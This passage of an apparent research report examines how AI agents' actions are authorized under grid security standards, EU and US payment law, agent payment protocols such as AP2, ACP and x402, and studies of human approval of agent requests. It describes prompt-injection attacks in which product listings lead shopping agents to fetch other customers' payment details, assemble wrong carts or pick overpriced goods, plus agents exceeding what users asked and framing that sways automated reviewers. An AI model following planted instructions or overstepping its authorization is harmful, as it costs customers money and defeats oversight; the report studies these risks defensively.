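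A utility can avoid depending on the answer by routing all agent sessions through the intermediate system, placing the gate there, and giving the agent its own identity. The operator's authentication would then start the session, but each command would still need its own permit.

Running the agent inside the protected network avoids the remote-access question, but the agent's computer then has to meet the standards. The most capable models usually run in the provider's cloud, where a utility would struggle to document every patch and configuration change. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a possible "100-series" of parallel, more flexible CIP standards for cloud and third-party systems. NERC's roadmap recommended raising its cloud project from medium to high priority.

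### Where the strict rules stop

According to NERC, most of the equipment that runs the high-voltage grid now falls into the low-impact category or below it. The detailed protections for high- and medium-impact systems cover a smaller share of the grid than a decade ago, and that share is still shrinking. An attacker or a faulty agent could cause serious trouble by acting on many small sites at once.

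In March 2026, FERC approved CIP-003-11, a stronger standard for low-impact systems (FERC, 2026). T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports that it requires utilities to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords and detect intrusions. The standard only suggests multi-factor authentication for these systems, but NERC's roadmap proposes making it mandatory.

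Commands are also weakly protected on their way from a control center to a substation or power plant. The CIP-012 standard requires utilities to protect data sent between control centers, but it doesn't cover these links, which often run over a telephone company's network. Even if a gate in the control center correctly approves a command, an intruder on that network could alter it or send another. To prevent this, the utility would have to encrypt and authenticate the link or put the final check in the substation. NERC recommends studying how to extend the protections to such links.

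### What NERC and FERC have said about AI

NERC's roadmap ranks attacks on AI tools 21st of 22 security risks, and utilities placed them 18th in a survey. In NERC's example, someone poisons the training data of an autonomous voltage system, which then moves transformer settings back and forth until customers lose power. The roadmap contains no recommendation specific to AI, and its list of risks doesn't include an agent making a dangerous mistake without being attacked.

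The low rank is weak evidence that the risk is small. NERC's likelihood score depends partly on how many similar incidents have already happened, so a new technology ranks near the bottom almost automatically. The survey also dates from July 2025, about a year before the Medicare portal incident. NERC treats the scores as rough categories, not precise rankings.

Since January, the regulators' formal action on AI has mostly concerned data centers as electricity customers. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* describes a July 16 order that gives NERC until the end of 2026 to file mandatory standards for large computing loads, whose demand can change almost instantly. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent FERC a proposal in November. These rules address how much power an AI data center draws, not whether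 an AI agent may open a breaker.

NERC has taken a softer approach to AI in operations. Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* reports that NERC, in comments to the Department of Energy, wrote that AI can support grid operations, planning and security and that it would monitor the risks. NERC is also a founding member of SAFERai.power, an initiative of the research institute EPRI. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* says the project will produce an open-source toolkit that sorts AI uses by risk and level of autonomy. The toolkit could help utilities decide which actions an agent may take alone, but using it would be voluntary.

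### The CISA guidance

The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which explicitly covers language models and AI agents. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the document with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries.

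The guidance's strongest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails, and staff to keep the skills to do so. Operators should also be able to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading. This is similar to Xia's use of independent meters, though under the guidance people do the checking.

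CISA's network advice fits a permit gate well. It prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system without giving it persistent access back in. An agent could then read the exported measurements and leave its proposals with a broker outside the control network, and a gate inside the network would collect them. CISA also recommends logging the AI under an identity distinct from ordinary users and machines, which would answer part of the question CIP-005 leaves open.

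None of this is binding. The document explicitly creates no requirements, and it doesn't set a threshold for which commands a person must approve.

### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is an international series of security standards for industrial control systems. A company divides its equipment into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. It then chooses a target security level for each zone, from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 against well-funded attackers with specialist skills.

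The series treats software as a kind of user. From level 2, a control system must be able to identify and authenticate programs as well as people, and enforce permissions for both. At level 3, each program needs a unique identity, so two agents couldn't share one account. Level 4 adds dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the physical process. The series also requires outputs to go to a predetermined state when normal operation fails. This matters for a gate that fails closed, because the safe state of a breaker isn't always "open".

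IEC 62443 comes closer to a rule for agents than the CIP standards do, but permissions attach to roles, and a role that may open breakers may usually open them at any time. Companies also don't have to follow IEC 62443 unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

### The European rules

The EU's NIS2 directive sets general cybersecurity duties for essential sectors, including electricity. Companies must manage risks from suppliers, control access, and use multi-factor authentication where appropriate. Senior management must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. After a significant incident, a company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These duties would cover a hijacked agent, but NIS2 doesn't address individual commands.

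The EU also has a network code for electricity cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, that covers risks to electricity flows between countries. Authorities identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" companies by how much a cyberattack on them could disrupt those flows, and the critical-impact ones must apply more advanced controls. The code's controls for suppliers could also apply to the provider of an agent's model. Like NERC's standards, the code concentrates on the largest risks, so an agent at a small distribution utility may fall under NIS2 alone or under neither.

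The authority to operate the grid comes from a different EU law, the 2017 guideline on transmission system operation. Transmission companies have to train and certify the employees who run the grid in real time, and an uncertified employee may not work unsupervised in the control room. The EU AI Act adds duties for some AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, but it doesn't give an AI system the status of a certified operator.

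## How is an agent's payment shown to be authorized?

A bank needs evidence that a customer agreed to pay a particular shop, because it can't check by simulation whether she wanted to pay, as a utility can check a command. Since 2019, EU banks have had to obtain this evidence for most online payments, in a form that closely resembles a permit.

### A code for one amount and one payee

When a customer pays online in the EU, her bank must normally check two independent factors, such as her phone and her fingerprint. This is called strong customer authentication. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds "dynamic linking", which ties the approval code to one payment. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, generate a code specific to both, and accept only a code that matches what she originally agreed to. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the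 code.

Suppose an agent finds a coffee machine for €180 while the customer has her phone at hand. Her banking app shows the amount and the shop's name, and she approves with her fingerprint. The app might then compute

code = MAC(k; 180.00, shop's account, payment number)

MAC is a message authentication code, a short value that only the holders of the secret key *k* can compute, here the customer's phone and her bank. The bank repeats the calculation with the payment order it receives. If the shop has meanwhile added €15 for delivery, the bank calculates with 195.00, gets a different value and refuses the payment. The customer then has to see the new amount and approve again. The same happens if someone has replaced the shop's account number.

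The regulation doesn't prescribe this method. Its recitals also mention one-time passwords and digital signatures (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018), so a customer's signature over the amount and payee could serve as the authentication code.

Dynamic linking doesn't cover the goods, so the code remains valid even if the agent has ordered the wrong coffee machine. The link is also less informative for large batches. A company can approve many payments with one code, which is specific to the total and to all the payees. But a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA). Replacing one of them after approval would invalidate the code, but few people would notice a wrong number before approving the file.

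### When the customer is asleep

Now suppose the customer tells her agent on Friday evening to buy the machine from any reputable shop once the price falls below €200. At three in the morning, the agent finds one for €179. She is asleep and cannot approve the exact amount and payee, and she could not have approved them when she gave the instruction because neither was known yet.

An exception in the current rules might cover this purchase. Under Article 18 of the same regulation, a payment provider may skip strong authentication for a remote payment that its risk analysis rates as low-risk, up to €100, €250 or €500 depending on the provider's fraud rate. A payment of €179 could qualify, but the customer can't count on it, and if authentication were skipped, the bank would have no code to show that she agreed to this amount and this shop. Other exceptions cover sellers on the customer's trusted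 list, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and remote payments of up to €30 within cumulative limits. None of these would cover a first purchase of €179 from a shop that isn't on her list. For card payments, a customer can approve an amount for a seller to block before the final price is known, as hotels often ask guests to do, but she still has to know who the seller is.

According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), strong customer authentication is required when the customer initiates an electronic payment. A phone company that collects a monthly bill under an earlier agreement initiates the payment itself, so the customer doesn't need to approve a new code each month. A shopping agent acts for the customer, who has no earlier agreement with the shop, so its payment doesn't count as one that the seller initiates.

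The EU's new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace much of this framework. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that it clarifies when strong authentication applies and how merchant-initiated payments are treated. Clearer rules for merchant-initiated payments don't solve the problem of a payer's agent that picks the merchant later. The European Commission drafted the original proposal in 2023, before shopping agents were a practical concern.

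Other parts of the deal would limit the damage. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, banks will have to offer spending limits, refuse a payment if the payee's name and account identifier don't match, and cover customers' losses if the bank lacks appropriate fraud prevention. A name check would catch some redirected payments, but not a payment to a real shop that the customer wouldn't have chosen.

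The EU's Payment Services Regulation isn't yet a reliable basis for designing an agent. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025, and Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors approved it on April 22. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, wrote that Parliament's plenary vote, formal adoption and publication were still to come. They expected publication in the second half of 2026 and a compliance deadline in the first half of 2028. Finologee, a payment technology vendor, says the regulation will generally apply 21 months after it enters into force, which happens 20 days after publication. On that schedule, publication in December 2026 would move the deadline to autumn 2028.

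### Who bears the loss in the United States

American law has no equivalent of dynamic linking for ordinary consumer payments. It relies more on rules about who pays when something goes wrong. Regulation E contains these rules for debit cards and transfers from consumer accounts.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer whose card is stolen and used loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and generally at most $500 if she tells it later. If she also fails to report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, she can lose more through later transfers.

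But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it her card, code or other means of access. This exclusion lasts until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If she gives her brother her card and PIN to withdraw $100 and he withdraws $900, she is liable for the full $900 under the official commentary.

A consumer who gives an agent her banking password may have to bear the loss if the agent spends $900 instead of $100. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the agent itself is probably not one. To leave the loss with her, the bank could argue either that the agent is merely her tool and she made the transfer herself, or that she gave access to the company that runs the agent.

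Prompt injection makes it harder to determine whether a payment was authorized. Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. But an attacker who plants instructions on a web page for the agent to read may never obtain the password, because the agent already has it. The consumer has a good argument that she never authorized the attacker, but Regulation E doesn't address this case directly. Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50 but treats apparent authority as authority. A cardholder who lets an agent present itself to shops as her representative may therefore be unable to rely on the cap.

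### Business transfers and dual control

Most large business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. A bank can hold a customer to a payment order that nobody at the company authorized if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it and acted in good faith. To decide whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, courts consider the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.

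One common procedure is dual control, in which one person prepares a payment and another releases it, each with their own login. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), criminals used a company's credentials to send $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank had offered dual control, but the company declined it in writing, and a federal appeals court left the company with the loss. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), another appeals court found a bank's procedure commercially unreasonable. The bank's software had flagged the fraudulent transfers as very risky, but the bank let them through without telling the customer.

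An agent fits easily into dual control if it only prepares payments and a person releases them. Dual control fails if the agent can also use the second login, or if a second agent releases payments after reading the same forged invoice. Two people can also make the same mistake, for instance if both rely on a supplier record that already contains a fraudster's bank account.

Even when the bank has followed a reasonable procedure, the customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order didn't come from anyone the customer had entrusted with payments or from anyone who had gained access through the customer's systems. That would be difficult to prove if an attacker had hijacked the customer's own agent.

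Article 4A also gives companies a way to limit an agent. A bank can hold a customer to an unauthorized order only if it complied with the customer's written instructions restricting which orders it accepts. A company could instruct the bank to accept orders from the agent's login only if they go to listed suppliers and stay below $10,000. The bank can refuse instructions that conflict with its contract, but if it accepts them and then ignores them, it generally bears the loss on an unauthorized order.

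### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates as evidence of what a customer allowed. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods. A Payment Mandate shows the companies that handle the money that the agent may pay for them.

If the customer is present, the purchase works like this:

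1. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, each with a digest of that checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code without a language model, shows the customer the purchase and obtains a signature.
4. The credential provider, which holds her payment details, verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this purchase. The card network may verify the mandate too.
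5. The merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout. The agent receives a signed receipt for each mandate.

If the merchant changes the price after step 3, the digest no longer matches and the mandates fail verification. This check is as strict as dynamic linking and also covers the goods. But the verifier may accept a signature from an agent provider it trusts instead of one made with the customer's own credential. The mandate then proves the customer's consent only if the provider recorded it correctly.

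When the customer is absent, AP2 uses "open" mandates. Before going to bed, she could approve any purchase of this coffee machine for up to €200 from five named shops. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry time. At three in the morning, the agent creates "closed" mandates for a €179 purchase from one shop and signs them with its key. The merchant and the credential provider then check that the purchase falls within her limits.

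This may be good evidence of what she wanted, but it doesn't obviously satisfy Article 5, because she signed for a range of prices and shops, and the agent signed for the exact amount and payee.

AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, which is meant to stop it from using one mandate to buy five coffee machines from five shops. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. One shop can't see what the agent has bought at another, so a shared party such as the credential provider has to track the mandate's use. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) studied this kind of reuse and found that verifiers need to both accept each mandate only once and tie it to its transaction, because neither check was enough alone.

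The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves it to others to decide how to retain these records and handle disputes. According to AP2's documentation, the first version supports payment methods such as credit and debit cards, and support for real-time bank transfers is planned.

### Card networks, OpenAI and Stripe

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant distinguish a recognized shopping agent from other automated traffic. The agent signs its web request, and the signature covers the merchant's address, a short validity period and a single-use value. The merchant checks the signature against a public key in a directory. This identifies the agent and protects the request against changes, but doesn't set a spending limit. Visa handles limits separately, by comparing payments with instructions the customer approved earlier.

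Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token in place of the card number. In a related specification, Verifiable Intent, the customer signs limits and the agent signs the purchase it makes within them, much like AP2's open and closed mandates. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, consider Verifiable Intent mainly a source of evidence for disputes, not a way to prevent a bad payment.

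In OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the customer approves a purchase in the agent's application and doesn't need to sign a mandate. The application then requests a restricted token from a payment provider. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on the token's amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry. The token's issuer can refuse a charge above the permitted amount. These limits are as narrow as those in AP2's closed mandates, but the evidence that the customer agreed to them is mostly in the application's own records.

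A fourth approach, x402, comes from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and often uses stablecoins such as the dollar-pegged USDC. The customer's wallet signs a message listing the payer, payee, amount, time window and a random number that can be used only once. A separate company, the facilitator, usually submits the signed payment to the blockchain, where a program checks only the signed fields.

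| Scheme | Who signs what | Limits | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, customer present | Merchant signs the checkout; customer or trusted agent provider signs the mandates | One checkout | Merchant, credential provider, payment processor |
| AP2, customer absent | Customer or trusted provider signs open mandates; agent signs closed ones | Whatever the open mandates contain | The same parties |
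| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent signs its web request | One merchant address and a short period; no spending limit | Merchant |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Customer signs limits; agent signs the purchase | Limits the customer chose | Parties to the payment, or an investigator afterwards |
| ACP | No signed customer mandate; signatures on requests are optional | Amount, currency, merchant, session, expiry | Issuer of the token |
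| x402 with stablecoins | Customer's wallet signs the payment | Payee, amount, time, single use | Program on the blockchain |

### Limits that nobody enforces

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) examines what happens when a mandate contains terms that the wallet's signature doesn't cover, a mismatch it calls the "authority gap". The researchers tested 12 ways to authorize a stablecoin payment against violations such as a wrong payee, a late payment or a different order. All 31,800 trials, run on local copies of deployed code, gave the results the researchers had derived from the rules.

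The signature on the usual x402 payment fixed the amount, payee and expiry but didn't identify the order, so a payment for one order could pass as payment for another at the same price. In a sample of 26,653 payments on Coinbase's network, 98.7% used a method that lets anyone holding the signed payment submit it. The money still goes to the payee the customer signed for, whoever submits the payment.

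To tie a payment to its order, the wallet can sign a digest of the order, which the merchant can recompute, instead of a random number. Restricting who may submit the payment is harder. If a facilitator submits it for a merchant with an ordinary account, the money has to pass through a separate program that checks the facilitator's identity. The wallet then shows that program as the payee instead of the merchant, so enforcement improves but the customer sees less informative details when approving the payment. You et al. built a minimal version, which rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their test. It cost 25% more in network fees than a payment that only the recipient can submit.

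### A valid signature on a bad purchase

Louck and colleagues tested whether text in a product listing could mislead AP2's sample shopping agent. They ran the unmodified sample software for purchases with the customer present, using fictional customers and a malicious merchant. They tried three kinds of attack.

In the first attack, the listing got the agent to look up another customer's payment details in 90% of 50 trials. In the second, the agent assembled a cart with the wrong price, product or payee in 56% of 50 trials. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that is the samples' default. The researchers reached these rates by improving the wording over three rounds, starting from 32% and 14% in the first. The final rates therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve, not how often a typical listing would cause trouble.

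The third attack used a false factual claim in the listing, such as that the cheaper product was discontinued, rather than an instruction, and the agent recommended a more expensive product. This worked in 73.3% of 90 trials with the successor model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Success rates across 17 Google models ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41.1% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. When Claude did not follow the claim, it was often because it sought to check availability first.

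Limits in the mandate would have helped in some cases. The sample agent in the main test left them empty, but AP2's other sample agent sets allowed payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied those limits to the bad carts that 27 models had produced in a related experiment. The payee list blocked all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum equal to the expected price blocked all 534 inflated ones. Neither limit stopped any of the 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed. Comparing each cart with the products the agent displayed can catch those items.

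No such check can detect the third attack, because the cart correctly lists a real product at its real price. Comparing the cart with the listing blocked none of 68 successful attacks of this kind. Louck and colleagues propose asking the customer before buying anything more expensive than the cheapest match, unless she has stated a budget. This rule flagged all 68 attacks. When customers legitimately asked for a more expensive product, it also interrupted all 16 requests that stated no budget, but none of the 8 that stated one. Stating a budget therefore saves the customer from unnecessary questions, but lets the agent pick an overpriced product within that budget.

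*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already shown that prompt injection could affect AP2's agents, but according to Louck and colleagues it tested only one shopping task, ten times. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), Aviv, Gandh and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated those eight on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment existed.

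In one demonstration, a customer wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and the agent prepares an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on the payee. A second agent should have objected, but someone had loosened its instructions in an earlier update. The customer signs because the approval screen makes the higher limit look like a routine part of checkout. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state plainly when any payee is allowed, and refuse a maximum above the customer's own limit.

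Jiang and colleagues used the mathematical tool Tamarin to search models of four protocols for sequences of valid steps that lead to a bad outcome. They found 40 previously undocumented problems: 13 in x402, 12 in a similar protocol called MPP, 10 in AP2 and 5 in ACP. These are flaws in the models, supported in some cases by tests of real code, and they wouldn't necessarily all work as attacks on live services. One AP2 flaw weakens the payee list. If the merchant's identifier is blank, the sample verification code compares names and websites instead, so a different merchant with the same name and website passes. One version of ACP's interface doesn't require the identifier that prevents a retry from becoming a second payment.

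### What financial supervisors said in 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, consulted in 2026 on twelve sound practices for the use of AI. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* reports that the draft says agents may take unauthorized actions that nobody can put right, and that people can't monitor every agent decision in real time. The draft suggests that banks may need another AI system to help with monitoring. GOLDAi objects that such monitoring still doesn't establish who authorized an action, and it wants banks to make and record an explicit decision before each consequential action. Its founder discloses a commercial interest, since the company has a prototype that uses parts of this design and a patent application is pending. The proposal is nonetheless close to the gate that Bhattarai and Vu recommend.

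The three main US federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk on April 17, 2026. According to GOLDAi, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose controls through their general risk management. The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based processes, so a payment agent and the rule-based gate that checks it could both fall outside it. A bank's duties on internal controls, security and consumer protection still apply to both.

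The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI agents. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks rely on existing risk frameworks and that supervisors should consider whether those will remain adequate. The Treasury has released an industry-led framework with 230 control objectives for AI in finance, but banks don't have to follow it.

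## When does human approval help, and what happens in an emergency?

Prescription law, grid standards and dual control at banks all rely on a person to decide on certain actions, and a gate refers to a person whatever its rules can't settle. Escalation makes an action safer only if that person notices a bad request and refuses it. Hospitals have decades of experience with this, because prescribing software interrupts physicians with warnings.

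### Medication alerts

When a physician orders a drug, the EHR may warn her about an allergy, an interaction or an unusual dose. She can change the order or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The table shows a few of the results.

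| Setting and type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, dose out of range | 93% | 89% |
| Emergency department, drug interactions | 94% | 60% |
| General wards, drug interactions | 57% | 40% |
| Outpatients, dose too high for the kidneys | 78% | 29% |
| Inpatients, drug allergies | 46% | 84% |

An override isn't necessarily an error. Clinicians wrongly overrode about 10 of every 100 dose alerts in intensive care and about 55 of every 100 kidney alerts in the outpatient study, even though the outpatient study had a lower total override rate.

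Many alerts are also of little use. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the relevant share for all drugs is probably higher. But a physician who sees about thirteen irrelevant alerts for each relevant one learns to click past them.

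Clinicians may override alerts less often when the alerts are more targeted. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break those drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts, with rates from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that targeting reduced overrides.

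These figures don't translate directly into approval rates for agents. A physician who overrides an alert is defending her own order against software that has pointed out a possible problem, while one who reviews an agent's order has to find any problem herself, in an order she didn't write. But the alert studies do show that a license and legal responsibility don't guarantee careful reading.

### Permission prompts

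Most evidence about agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

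In an experiment described in the August post, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

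Anthropic published this experiment to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, whereas a physician or grid operator is responsible for a real patient or network and might refuse much more often. However, as in real work, the dangerous request was rare and came without warning.

OpenAI's often-quoted approval rate of about 99% shows how often an automated reviewer, not a person, approved requests from the company's coding agent (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

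Some users stop reviewing individual actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention. Stepping in when something looks wrong is reasonable for code, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version, but it is too late once a patient has taken a drug.

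*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a preprint about agents' access to files, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users turned on automatic approval. Another preprint, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), suggests that software practitioners who keep approving requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a gate shouldn't treat their past approvals as permission for similar actions.

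None of these studies observed clinicians approving an agent's orders or operators approving its commands. The nearest evidence is from Utah's renewal pilot, where physicians wanted more information before accepting 9% of the renewals the system recommended.

### How many requests one person can review

In the November 2026 preprint *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues timed people as they approved or refused an agent's requests. The median decision took 16.3 seconds when the screen showed only a short description, and 33.2 seconds when it showed the likely consequence and the evidence for it.

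Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example in which a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which need a user's approval. At 33.2 seconds each, those approvals would take 6.6 hours.

Suppose a physician can spend 30 minutes of her shift on approvals. At 33.2 seconds each, she can review 54 requests. If her agent sends 200, she has nine seconds for each one. Participants took almost twice that long per request when shown the short description, and they still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The hospital would need four physicians with 30 minutes each to review all 200 properly.

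Unsafe requests would also be rare. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, this physician will see one about every five shifts. In the experiment, half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had much more reason to stay alert.

### Fewer requests

If fatigue makes reviewers careless, a gate that escalates fewer actions to them could be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the gate escalated all 125 coding actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, even though the gate now let some dangerous actions through without review.

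An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval under a policy that escalated most routine actions, but no chance under a more selective policy. These results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's experiment suggests that they do, but nobody has measured how fast reviewers tire in a hospital or control room.

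Fewer approval prompts didn't improve protection in one experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group first set standing rules, such as "never" or "ask" for spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the second group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the first.

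The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they were still asked about most of the actions that went too far, and they approved 67% of them. The group that decided on every action approved 40%. In a third group, a model handled the safe actions and asked about only ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for fatigue to matter, and some participants in the second group joined after random assignment had ended. Even so, asking people about the right actions doesn't help much if they can't tell why they should refuse them.

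A gate must also resist manipulation when it selects which requests to escalate. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules, not a language model, for the final decision on how risky an action is. For coding agents, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine requests to expand the set of actions that need no review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

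### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen and 12 decisions each.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool and parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
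| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but log entries from several steps earlier show that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. The fourth screen quotes the user's restriction, states that the attachment came from raw rows, and links to the log entries that prove it.

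Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is less certain that organizing those facts helped. After adjustment, the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

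A similar screen could help in the bank-details fraud that starts with a change of phone number. The finance manager would see that the number used to confirm the new account had been on file for only three days.

### Evidence the agent did not select

In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program records what the agent did, so the agent's own account never reaches the screen. Nobody has tested with people how much hiding that account matters on its own, but there is some evidence from automated review. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer was worse at catching unauthorized actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. The developers think the agent's framing influenced the reviewer's judgment, and such framing could probably influence a busy physician too.

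For a medication order, the approval screen should therefore get the laboratory results directly from the EHR. The physicians in Utah instead relied on what the system had collected.

An independent record can still be incomplete. In a separate test, the program that tracks consequences in Hossain and colleagues' design identified 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusts its summary may miss the other 13. The researchers recommend testing whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

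### The authority to refuse

A reviewer who gets blamed for every delay has a good reason to click "approve". None of these experiments varied reviewers' authority, so the case for giving them authority rests mainly on common sense. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently refuse when they care about the question and the plan is still easy to change, though they may reject a plan for reasons other than safety. A hospital could have its physicians review an agent's treatment plan first, as long as they also approve the exact dose.

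A reviewer also needs time, and a colleague to take over when she is busy. AWS recommends time limits on approvals, with escalation to a second reviewer.

The developers' solution is to replace most human review with a model. In OpenAI's example, the automated reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests, and only 3 of those reached the user. But it missed about 10% of test cases in which the agent went too far, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. An automated reviewer could block a bad prescription before the physician sees it, but it can't legally sign prescriptions.

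### When a delay is the greater danger

These experiments count a wrong approval as the serious failure and a delay as an inconvenience. Turan, for example, assigns a cost of 50 to allowing a prohibited action and a cost of 1 to interrupting a safe one. That ratio is wrong for a patient who needs a drug immediately. If *p* is the probability that a proposed action is wrong, waiting is better when

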